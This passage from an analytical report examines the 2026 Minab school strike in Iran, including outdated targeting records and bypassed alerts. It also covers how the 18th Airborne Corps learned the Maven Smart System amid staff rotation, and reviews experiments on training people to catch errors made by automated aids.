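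Several people had other chances to catch the mistake. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building more than once without updating the database, and the New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If that is right, the imagery's age does not fully explain the mistake, because an image from 2019 would have shown the fence, the separate entrance and the play area. Either the reviewers worked from older pictures, or they looked at a school and saw the naval base the record had led them to expect. The Vincennes crew made the second kind of mistake when they misread an airliner's altitude to fit what they expected.

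### Fewer people to look

A separate safeguard, the no-strike list, records protected places such as schools, hospitals and mosques. Wes Bryant, who led civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. The office had been working on the list but stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shrank the office, according to Bryant. Another former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of such cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

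Both men had reason to think well of the work they had seen cut. Current and former staff who spoke to ProPublica were more careful and said nobody could know whether a stronger team would have prevented the deaths. The cuts are better documented than their effect. According to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the centre lost most of its employees and got rid of a database of records. Over the same period it was building an AI assistant to speed up its work. The assistant may help the remaining staff do that, but it cannot use records the centre no longer keeps.

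Losing specialists also means losing their knowledge that a list is out of date, which the list itself usually doesn't record. Bryant's colleagues knew not to treat a missing entry as proof that a building was military. A newcomer who searched the no-strike list for the Minab school and found nothing could easily have concluded that the building was military.

The shortage of targeting specialists goes back further. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

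### Warnings that commanders bypassed

In an account CNN published in July 2026, three sources said that senior military officials had received messages that the intelligence behind the proposed targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*. The proposed targets went onto a strike list anyway, shortly before the war began. The New Arab notes that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. Two of the sources told CNN that commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

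If this is accurate, the strike does not fit the usual picture of automation bias, because commanders relied on a target record that was wrong and overrode an alert that was right. Training them to distrust automated systems in general would have helped them little, since they needed to trust the alert more and the record less.

CNN's sources did not say how many records carried such an alert. If old data were as common in the Iran files as they had been in Syria, the alert may have appeared on a large share of the list. Commanders would then have learned from it that they had a general problem, but not that Minab needed particular attention. People tend to stop reading a warning that appears on most of their screens, much as an analyst may stop opening flags that are usually false.

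Rechecking every target might still have been possible. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Anthropic's Claude, a language model embedded in the Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Spending ten minutes on each, looking at a current public map and searching for the address, would have taken about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Proper vetting against fresh satellite imagery takes longer, and The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes. But a ten-minute check might well have found a school with its own website and a visible playground.

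American doctrine provides for a more thorough but optional check, called target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it used this procedure. Human Rights Watch explains that the laws of war, by contrast, require an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

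### Did AI cause the strike or could it have prevented it?

Less than three weeks after the attack, Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the human analysts who build target lists from intelligence and satellite photographs. Early speculation had blamed AI, but according to the article, AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound was a "deliberate target", a fixed site that the military had selected in advance and probably kept on a list compiled over decades.

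Albergotti's sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake. Software can compare old and new images pixel by pixel. An internet search could have turned up the school, and a scan of Iranian business listings did. In the day or two before a strike, human reviewers would normally look over each target and could send anything odd for automated image comparison. Nobody has established whether they did so for Minab. Albergotti points out that without a comparison, a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to suspect anything.

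The Pentagon's own investigation apparently took a less favourable view of AI. Officials familiar with its findings told Bloomberg in September about a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026).

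These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Albergotti's explains how a school came to be on a military target list. People compiled the list and failed to correct it, and AI need not have played any part. Bloomberg's helps explain why the error went uncorrected in the last days before the attack, when a limited number of reviewers were using software to get through a very large number of targets. CNN's explains why the warnings did not stop the attack. Bloomberg's sources knew what the investigators had found, whereas Albergotti wrote before the investigators submitted their first report in April.

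The phrase "heavy reliance on AI" is still vague. A planner may rely on AI to suggest a target, summarise the file on it or choose the weapon. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, from the Arms Control Association, covers a talk in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how Maven could also identify the unit best placed to strike and generate courses of action. Using software to match a missile to a target would have had no bearing on whether the target was a school, but reading an AI summary instead of opening the file might have been fatal. Without the investigators' report, outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, or whether any AI tool handled the Minab record.

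The claim that AI would have caught the error also needs qualifying. Software is well suited to comparing images of a fixed site, so it could plausibly have detected the change, but an analyst had already done so in 2019. That finding had no route into the target database, and an AI system's finding would have needed one too. Some targeting experts now hope for an automatic check of targets against services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomalies. Such a check would have produced a second warning about Minab. The first was a general warning about old data, and commanders bypassed it for the sake of speed. They might or might not have responded differently to a specific message that a public map showed a school at the target's coordinates.

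In March, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that they did not yet know why planners had used outdated information or who had failed to verify it. CNN has since reported a partial explanation for why planners used it. The public still does not know which officers bypassed the alerts, how many alerts they saw, or whether anyone looked at a recent picture of the site.

### What training could have changed

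A habit of asking how old a record is might have helped the analysts and reviewers who handled the Minab record. The answer can be hard to find because a record can have several dates. Someone may have reviewed a file last month using a photograph taken years earlier. The review date makes the record look current, but the site could have changed at any time since the photograph was taken. An instructor could teach this by giving trainees the 2013 picture of the Minab site and the old database entry, then asking what they would need to see before approving the target.

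The other habit is to find out what the system does not check. A planner who knew that the target database received nothing from certain other intelligence tools would have had a reason to search those tools separately. The planner should also have known that the no-strike list was incomplete. These facts can be taught in an hour, but they differ between systems and change whenever engineers connect two databases or an office stops maintaining a list. A newcomer who learned them from a departing colleague would need to keep confirming them. They probably belong in a short written record attached to the tool, with someone responsible for keeping it current.

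Neither habit would have linked the databases. Asking thousands of users to search several systems by hand is a poor substitute for that link, particularly in the days before a war. The failure was mainly at what Kahn and colleagues call the technical and organisational levels, where an individual user has little influence.

A better-trained analyst also would not have had the authority to stop the strike. According to CNN, senior officers had already received alerts that the data were old. An analyst who questioned the data's age would have learned the same thing and reported it, and that warning might have been bypassed too. Training can teach commanders what an alert means, but it is less likely to help when they already understand the alert and decide that speed matters more. Still, officers who had worked through a case like Minab might have judged the risk differently.

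A software control comparable to Patriot's Weapon Safe could have made the shortcut harder to take. It might keep a target off the strike list until a named person had confirmed it against recent evidence. Senior officers could presumably still override the control, but only one target at a time and under their own names, which would also leave investigators a clear record.

### Findings that few people could read

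The investigation began in March, with plans to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike, as NPR reported in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026). The interviews should have produced the best teaching material available on how experienced people came to approve a false target. But Central Command "locked down" what the interviews revealed, according to CNN's sources, and only a handful of officers could see the details. Other commanders, who were still launching strikes against Iran under the same pressures and quite possibly with records from the same database, could not learn what had gone wrong.

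Cohen also found that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of the standard damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said this stage almost always follows a noteworthy strike. They connected the decision to events a year earlier, when a similar assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency later lost his job.

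A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The official said the delay after April came from a need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That is believable given the database's history, but it does not explain why commanders who were still choosing targets could not have received an interim warning that left out names and blame. Investigators often have good reasons to protect testimony, since witnesses may speak less freely if their words will circulate, but a one-page notice about old records and unconnected tools would have revealed very little testimony.

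Delay does particular harm where staff rotate. An officer who began a one-year tour in the summer of 2025 would have helped with the February strikes and left in the summer of 2026, before the Pentagon released anything. The replacement would have known only what the newspapers had printed. Some of the people best able to explain the mistake to their successors had probably already left.

Trainers elsewhere have had to rely on public accounts. The Royal Australian Air Force has a learning page that uses Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign, to teach about automation bias, human oversight and testing. But an instructor who used Albergotti's account of Minab would teach that people need more help from AI, while one who used Bloomberg's might teach that people had relied on it too much. The details needed to establish the cause, and so choose between these lessons, are in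 the unpublished report.

In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the investigation, according to Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, although it had been nearly finished for months. By early December, there was still no sign that the Pentagon had published it. By comparison, after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Defense Department took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details of the operation.

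### Human approval and the September hearing

The Pentagon's standard reassurance about AI in targeting is that a person makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said so during the war in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, adding that AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. People seem to have made the decision at Minab, and they had a warning available to them.

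On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They were concerned that AI produces targets faster than people can confirm them. This was apparently the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, with five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing covered the criticism more fully than the military's answer to it.

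The criticism holds for Minab. An approver who sees only the target record can check that the coordinates match the listed base and that the base is a lawful target, and both checks would have passed. The approver needed time and a second source to discover the school, and a rule requiring approval doesn't guarantee either.

Human Rights Watch (2026), which sent one of the witnesses, wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules. That would slow the production of targets and might give reviewers more time, but it would leave the old database in use. In July, three House members from both parties introduced a narrower bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is closer to what the Minab reviewers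 needed, but much would depend on which sources counted. The military's target database is itself a non-AI source, and a commander who checked an AI-generated target in Minab against it would have found the site listed as a naval base.

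## Maven and the 18th Airborne Corps: learning an AI tool in a unit whose staff rotate

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, sends troops abroad at short notice. It began learning where the Maven Smart System went wrong years before American planners used the system in the war with Iran. Since 2020 corps staff have practised finding and striking targets in regular exercises, with Maven's developers working beside them. In that time the corps has had three commanders, and the colonel who led its work on Maven has retired.

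### What Maven does for an analyst

Maven brings satellite images, drone video, radar signals and intercepted communications together on one map. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the corps for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that without Maven, the Army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes have no easy access to satellite images. Algorithms search the images for objects such as tanks and highlight them for an analyst to review, and users can choose which algorithms to run. Once someone selects a target, the software sends the request to whoever must approve the strike, then to a unit that can fire, and finally back to analysts who assess the damage.

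Maven can be much faster than an analyst. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the programme, recounts how an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. The analyst took 40 seconds to see the man. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second.

The language model added to Maven in late 2024 can list targets by type and rank them by importance, as the Arms Control Association describes. Analysts can usually check a box that Maven draws around a tank by looking at the picture, but to check why one radar station ranks above another, they would have to read the intelligence on both.

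### Live exercises with the developers present

The exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, began as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters, writes St Clair (2025) in *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*. In the first live test, in late 2020, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank, and a Marine missile unit struck it. Passing the target to the Marines took 743 minutes. By August 2024 it took under one minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

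Between exercises, the developers worked in 90-day cycles. The corps set a goal, companies built or changed the software, and soldiers tried it, first in simulations and eventually with live fire at practice targets. Sometimes several companies attempted the same task so that the corps could compare the results. Engineers from the companies sat with the soldiers, taught them the system and noted what frustrated them. Some joined them on deployments abroad.

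In an exercise, unlike in much real intelligence work, somebody also knows the right answer. The organisers had put the inflatable tank there, so they could tell whether an algorithm had missed it.

Some soldiers at first dismissed the tool outright. With experience they developed what Probasco calls "justified skepticism". They switched off particular algorithms when accuracy dropped but kept using the rest, which is close to calibrated reliance. Once, they noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it for a wider range of conditions.

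It is unclear how often they got such decisions right. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise, mainly to explain how the Pentagon had managed to build useful software. The corps gave the team data and access, and the study is broadly admiring. Its most quoted finding is that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. This is a measure of efficiency, and Probasco gives no error rate for either cell. General Michael Kurilla, the corps's commander when the exercises began, also judged progress by how efficient targeting was.

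### Accuracy by terrain and weather

In 2024 Bloomberg reported Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%, according to a summary in Air Force Times. The software has changed since then, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer overall figure.

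Later reporting shows that the algorithms' accuracy varied by place. Their success rate was 70% in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that in Ukraine the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell an intact tank from one without its turret. Detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%, then recovered after companies retrained the algorithms on new images, which took time. The Pentagon has since gathered many images of Chinese ships, but accuracy at sea is still disappointing. On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray can interrupt tracking.

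Suppose a detector is right 70% of the time over desert and 30% over jungle. An office whose images are three-quarters desert and one-quarter jungle would measure an overall accuracy of 60%, the same as Maven's published figure. If the mix reversed, accuracy would fall to 40% without any change to the software. A newcomer who had learned only the 60% figure would expect jungle detections to be right twice as often as they are.

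A single figure can also obscure how many false detections analysts must dismiss. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine. At that rate, a search area of ten kilometres by ten would contain 1,000, and an analyst who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than eight hours to dismiss them all.

The confidence score that many tools attach to their outputs is a poor substitute for this knowledge. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting tool was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%. The general who described the case blamed the training data. An analyst needs something closer to a small table with separate accuracy figures for snow, jungle and open water, a date, and the software version. The soldiers who switched off failing algorithms probably had a rough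 sense of these figures.

### Who left the corps, and how practice passed on

Kurilla later led US Central Command. General Christopher Donahue took over the corps in March 2022, according to Business North Carolina, and handed it to Lieutenant General Gregory Anderson in December 2024. MeriTalk (2024) noted that the deputy commander who explained Maven's history to a conference in August 2024 had joined the corps only that June. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan led the corps's work on Maven, and Probasco credits him with much of its success. He has since retired, according to the biography in War Room's *Joe O'Callaghan*.

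Scarlet Dragon outlasted all these departures and was still running in spring 2026, an achievement for a programme that depended so much on a few enthusiasts. But this is stronger evidence about the programme than about what its users know. Probasco names the successive commanders but doesn't report how many analysts left between exercises or how quickly their replacements learned to spot a failing algorithm, and later accounts don't either.

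The lower ranks show signs of continuity. Chief Warrant Officer Sean Benson, the corps's senior imagery specialist, spoke for the exercise in December 2025 and again in Breaking Defense's *Army’s Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026). He described trying different ways to bring in data and keeping the most reliable. In the same article, Major Brandon Rose, a staff officer, said that logistics reports could be 18 to 24 hours old and inaccurate by the time they reached the corps. An officer who knows this will read a supply map differently from a newcomer who assumes it is live.

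The wider Army teaches Maven mainly in the classroom. In early 2026 it began preparing instructors and planned an eight-hour hands-on course for operators, along with lessons at its staff college (Stenson, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, 2026). By June the standard courses were a two-hour overview for senior leaders, six hours for basic operators and 40 hours for people who build displays and applications. There were also 70 tutorial videos and a chatbot (Mission Command Center of Excellence, *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions*, 2026).

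The Army's descriptions of these courses cover mapping, combining data and building applications, but not where the detections fail. Six hours may well be enough to learn the controls. Another headquarters, I Corps, introduced the whole system in six weeks, according to a podcast from War Room (2025). Neither period is likely to include enough changes of weather and terrain for users to see many failures.

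The Pentagon's number of Maven users also roughly doubled in 2026, from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Even if nobody had left, about half the users in September would have had less than nine months' experience.

### The arithmetic of turnover

Suppose each tour lasts T months and a newcomer needs L months to become proficient. Each post then has a proficient person for T − L months out of every T, so if arrivals are spread evenly, the share of proficient staff at any time is (T − L)/T.

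Nobody has published how long it takes to become proficient with Maven, so any value of L is an assumption. Nine months is about as long as the Army took to qualify an enlisted Patriot operator.

| Time to proficiency | 12-month tour | 24-month tour | 36-month tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 25% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 6 months | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| 3 months | 75% | 87.5% | 92% |

If L is nine months, a cell of 20 people would have 12 or 13 proficient members on two-year tours and five on one-year tours. Halving the tour reduces the number of proficient staff by 60% because the learning period stays the same length. The proficient share depends only on the ratio of L to T, so reducing the learning period from nine months to three on a one-year tour has the same effect as tripling the tour.

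Real people improve gradually, and some arrive with experience from another unit. The formula's average can also hide long gaps. If a whole unit arrives together for a year and leaves together, 25% means that nobody is proficient for the first nine months and everybody is for the last three.

Maven lets a small cell do the work of a much larger one, so each departure does more harm. One analyst is 5% of a 20-person cell but only 0.05% of a 2,000-person one. In the small cell, that analyst may be the only person who knows how the detector performs in snow.

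### When the software changes during a tour

People who stay in their posts can also lose proficiency if the Pentagon replaces the tool. In 2026 it barred Anthropic, whose language model was part of Maven, and recruited OpenAI and other companies in its place. DefenseScoop reported that officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. The Pentagon also wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release.

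In the worst case, replacing the tool makes everyone start learning again. If L is nine months, the unit then has no proficient staff for nine months, however long its tours are. After that, the proficient share returns to 62.5% on two-year tours. With a new tool every 12 months, the share would be zero for nine months of each year and 62.5% for the other three, an average of about 16%. With a new tool every nine months, the unit would never have a proficient analyst.

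Most updates do far less damage than this. A new language model doesn't change the image detectors, and an analyst who has learned to ask for the original source keeps that habit. But an analyst who has learned to dismiss detections in snow may keep dismissing them after the developers fix the fault.

### How fast organisations forget

Economists and management researchers have measured the loss of institutional knowledge mainly in factories, where they can see how much work each unit of output takes. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War. Yards became more productive as they gained experience, but their productivity depended much more on recent output than on older output. The estimates implied that a yard lost about 25% of its knowledge each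 month. Without new production, only about 3% would have remained after a year.

That rate is hard to believe, and later work found a slower one. Peter Thompson reworked the shipyard records in 2007 and put the loss at roughly 4% to 6% a month, which leaves between half and two-thirds after a year. In a 2000 study of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, Lanier Benkard estimated that the company kept about 61% of its experience from one year to the next. When Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, the labour needed for each aircraft rose instead of continuing to fall.

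Argote and colleagues tested whether hiring and departures explained the loss in the shipyards and found no clear effect. This may be because the yards had divided the work into standard tasks that a new welder could learn quickly. Guy David and Tanguy Brachet (2011) studied ambulance companies, where crews have to use more judgement, and found that staff turnover contributed about twice as much to forgetting as the decay of individual skills.

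An analyst's work is probably closer to the ambulance crew's. None of these studies measured how well people judge an AI tool, so their percentages should not go into the turnover formula. But comparing shipyards with ambulances suggests that turnover does less harm when an organisation has built its knowledge into procedures and equipment. For example, a detector that switches itself off in snow would protect a unit however often its analysts changed.

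### Handovers and longer tours

The simplest way to shorten the learning period is to have newcomers work beside the people they are replacing. In a cell with 20 posts and one-year tours, a month's overlap in each post would require about 22 people instead of 20. If that month reduced the time to proficiency from nine months to six, the cell would have about 11 proficient people instead of five. The three-month reduction is a guess, but even a smaller reduction could justify two extra salaries.

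The 166th Regional Support Group, a reserve unit in Puerto Rico, tried part of this in June 2026. It was about to take over from another unit and had not known it could train on that unit's Maven products. Instructors copied the products for the group, which made one officer responsible for maintaining them. The training centre says this put the group months ahead of schedule.

A copied display shows the incoming unit what the outgoing unit looked at, but not which data feeds the outgoing unit had stopped trusting. To learn that, the incoming unit has to talk with the outgoing one, preferably about particular outputs that turned out to be wrong.

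Longer tours have the most predictable effect, as the table shows, but they can keep officers from getting the varied experience they need for promotion. Probasco recommends exempting gifted leaders from normal personnel rules when they are making progress with a new technology. Such an exemption might have kept someone like O'Callaghan in place, but it would not help the analyst who opens the images. An organisation that can lengthen only some tours would gain more by lengthening those in posts that take longest to learn.

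### Experts who stay

Permanent civilian staff avoid the problem of short tours. If permanent civilians filled four of the 20 posts in the one-year example, the cell would have eight proficient people instead of five once those civilians had learned the job. The civilians could also teach the other 16 people. The contractors who ran Patriot's simulators filled much the same role.

Software companies' engineers already do some of this teaching for Maven. They know the tool best, but their employers sell it, so they may not be the best people to teach soldiers when to switch it off. Civilian posts are also easy to cut, as happened to the Pentagon's civilian harm specialists before the Minab strike. A unit with one permanent expert can come to depend on that person as much as it once depended on an analyst who was due to leave.

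Warrant officers are a military alternative, and Hawley and colleagues proposed them as the remedy for Patriot. The Army already has them for imagery, as Benson's role at the corps shows. In October 2025 the Army created a career field for AI officers and considered opening it to warrant officers, according to DefenseScoop (2025). In June 2026 another group of soldiers graduated as software warrant officers, a new speciality (Morris, 2026, *Army Software Factory NCOs become warrant officers*).

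Specialists like these should need less time to learn a new tool because they understand how such systems generally fail, but they will still have to learn local conditions whenever they move. The Army would also need to keep experienced imagery specialists, because someone who can build an application is not necessarily good at judging a blurred picture of a vehicle.

### Error logs and lessons-learned centres

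A written log can remain in the unit after the staff who wrote it rotate out. A useful entry would record what the tool got wrong, the terrain and weather, the software version, and how someone discovered the mistake. The log also needs some count of correct outputs, because newcomers who read only about failures could learn to ignore a good detector. Twelve false tank detections in snow are alarming if the tool flagged 15 tanks there, but much less so if it flagged 400.

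After each software update, the person responsible for the log should rerun the old cases and mark the entries that no longer apply.

The Center for Army Lessons Learned exists to share such knowledge between units, and it places military analysts in corps headquarters. Getting people to find what it and others have collected is harder. In August 2026 an Army official said that more than 1,600 databases held observations, reviews of past operations, doctrine and course material, according to AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026). The Army had begun loading them into an AI search tool called VICTOR, which it planned to start releasing in October.

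VICTOR is meant to adjust what it shows when a soldier moves to another region. An analyst leaving the desert for Korea might then get warnings about snow even if they didn't know to ask for them. This could have helped with something like the 2019 note about the Minab school. But VICTOR can only find what somebody wrote down, and analysts will have to judge whether its summaries are right.

### The case for rotation

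Staff rotation also benefits the organisations it disrupts. Kurilla took the corps's approach to Central Command and introduced elements of Maven there. If Kurilla and the staff around O'Callaghan had stayed at Fort Bragg for a decade, the corps might have become very good at using Maven while the rest of the military learned more slowly.

The people Probasco credits with Maven's success also had broad careers. O'Callaghan had served in the Navy before becoming an Army artillery officer. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the project at the Pentagon, had worked in intelligence, operational planning and acquisition. Probasco concludes that leaders need to understand operations, technology and contracting. Someone would be unlikely to learn all of that in one post.

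Another argument for rotation is that newcomers bring fresh eyes, though most of the support for it is theoretical. James March's 1991 paper *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* simulated an organisation whose members learned from its shared beliefs and also helped to correct them. Some turnover could improve those beliefs because newcomers, who knew less on average than the people they replaced, had not yet absorbed the organisation's mistakes. When the outside world changed over time, the beliefs of an organisation without turnover gradually became less accurate.

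Frequent software updates create those changing conditions. A veteran's knowledge can be two versions out of date, and a successor who learns closely from a veteran picks up bad habits along with good ones. Before 2003, for example, a veteran Patriot missile operator would have taught a successor to trust the system without question.

A newcomer's doubts are most useful in the first few weeks, before the unit's habits feel normal. After a month, a commander could ask each new analyst which outputs people in the unit accept without opening the image. The unit's longest-serving specialist would then have to explain the reason for each habit, or acknowledge that nobody remembers it.

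## Experiments on warning people about AI errors and letting them meet some

The easiest way to teach newcomers that a tool makes mistakes is to tell them, in a briefing or a line of text on the screen. Another way is to let them practise with the tool while it makes some. Psychologists tested both methods with automated aids in the 2000s, and researchers have recently run related experiments with language models.

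Training needs to do more than make people wary. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI and distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification directly. So if people follow fewer wrong outputs after training, it is often unclear whether they checked and found the errors or just used the tool less.

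### General warnings

ChatGPT carries a warning that it can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three written cases, read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for a different diagnosis, and could then change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw the warning prominently displayed. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% of the time without it.

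This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title suggests. The students gave the advice only about half the weight that people give an adviser in comparable experiments, so a warning had little room to reduce that weight further. The cases also deliberately included signs of both diagnoses, so a student who switched had not necessarily made a mistake. Because so few students switched, the trial could not rule out that the warning halved or doubled the odds of switching.

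In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo and colleagues, 2024), 400 people answered logic and estimation questions, read a language model's advice and answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, some with its uncertain parts highlighted, and some in a form that only implied the answer. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also rejected more good advice. In some situations, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

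Blanchard and colleagues concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one of the studies it helped people verify errors in three kinds of task. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) similarly found that instructions about simple features of how an algorithm worked substantially improved the performance of people using it, while a confidence rating on each item did not. But teaching failure patterns can backfire. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), it made people better at predicting a language model's failures in ten subjects and worse in four.

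### Teaching people about automation bias

A lesson can also cover the user's own tendency to over-rely on automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tried this in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), an experiment where students worked alone or in pairs on a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Training about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

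One likely reason is that a wrong recommendation gives the user something to check. When an aid fails to raise an alarm, even a user who has learned to question its output has nothing to check. The result concerns errors, so it does not show how much more people checked.

Pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid had not reported and to follow wrong directives. Putting a second analyst at the same screen may therefore add little protection if both expect the tool to alert them.

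### Meeting errors in a spacecraft simulator

The clearest comparison between warning people about AI errors and letting them experience some comes from a laboratory in Berlin. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by calling up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

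On the first day, the students practised finding and fixing faults by hand. On the second day, they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly for half the students through an hour of practice. For the others, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenters gave feedback to make sure that these students noticed the misses.

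Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis of the fourteenth.

In the two minutes before each fault, students who had experienced missed alarms in training looked up about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only received the warning. When the aid missed the tenth fault, 18% of the first group (apparently two of 11) failed to catch it in time, compared with 80% of the second (apparently eight of ten). The groups were tiny, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

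The benefit did not extend to diagnoses. Both groups looked up about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. At the fourteenth fault, the aid gave a false diagnosis and 74% of the students followed it, with little difference between the groups. All of them had already been through two missed alarms during the test, the second just one fault earlier. Many had learned to watch for missed alarms but still trusted the aid's diagnoses.

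Checking more did help, up to a point. On earlier faults, students who caught the false diagnosis had looked up 89% of the relevant readings, while those who followed it had looked up 49%. But about a fifth of those who followed it did so even though they had just called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had already run the complementary experiment, reported in 2006 and more fully in 2008. It also had 24 participants, but the aid gave some of them false diagnoses in training. These participants later verified diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, but they did not look up more readings while the aid was silent. The researchers cautioned that the training might not be enough to prevent errors of commission.

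| Training | Errors of commission | Errors of omission |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson on automation bias (Skitka and colleagues) | Fewer | No change |
| Meeting false diagnoses (Manzey and colleagues) | More checking of diagnoses, but no reliable drop in errors | No extra checking between alarms |
| Meeting missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | No change | Far fewer at the first missed alarm |

People seem to learn about the kind of error they encounter. An analyst who has seen a detector mark snowdrifts as tanks will probably check its detections more carefully, but may not search images where it marked nothing. To teach both habits, trainers have to show analysts missed targets as well as false detections.

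The students had also learned to diagnose faults by hand before using the aid, so they knew which readings to consult. Someone who has only worked with a tool may doubt an output without knowing how to check it. Newcomers to an intelligence unit may need some practice without the tool as part of learning to question it.

### The first error on the job

The advantage of meeting errors in training disappeared quickly. When the aid missed the thirteenth fault, only 22% of the students who had merely received a warning missed it too, almost the same share as among those who had met errors in training. The warned students seem to have learned about as much from one missed alarm during the test as the others had learned from the training.

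This training therefore matters most before an analyst first notices an AI error at work. Newcomers will soon learn anyway if errors are common and somebody points them out. But in a unit where errors are rare, the hour of practice might be the only time an analyst sees the AI fail during a tour, and its effect would have to last for months.

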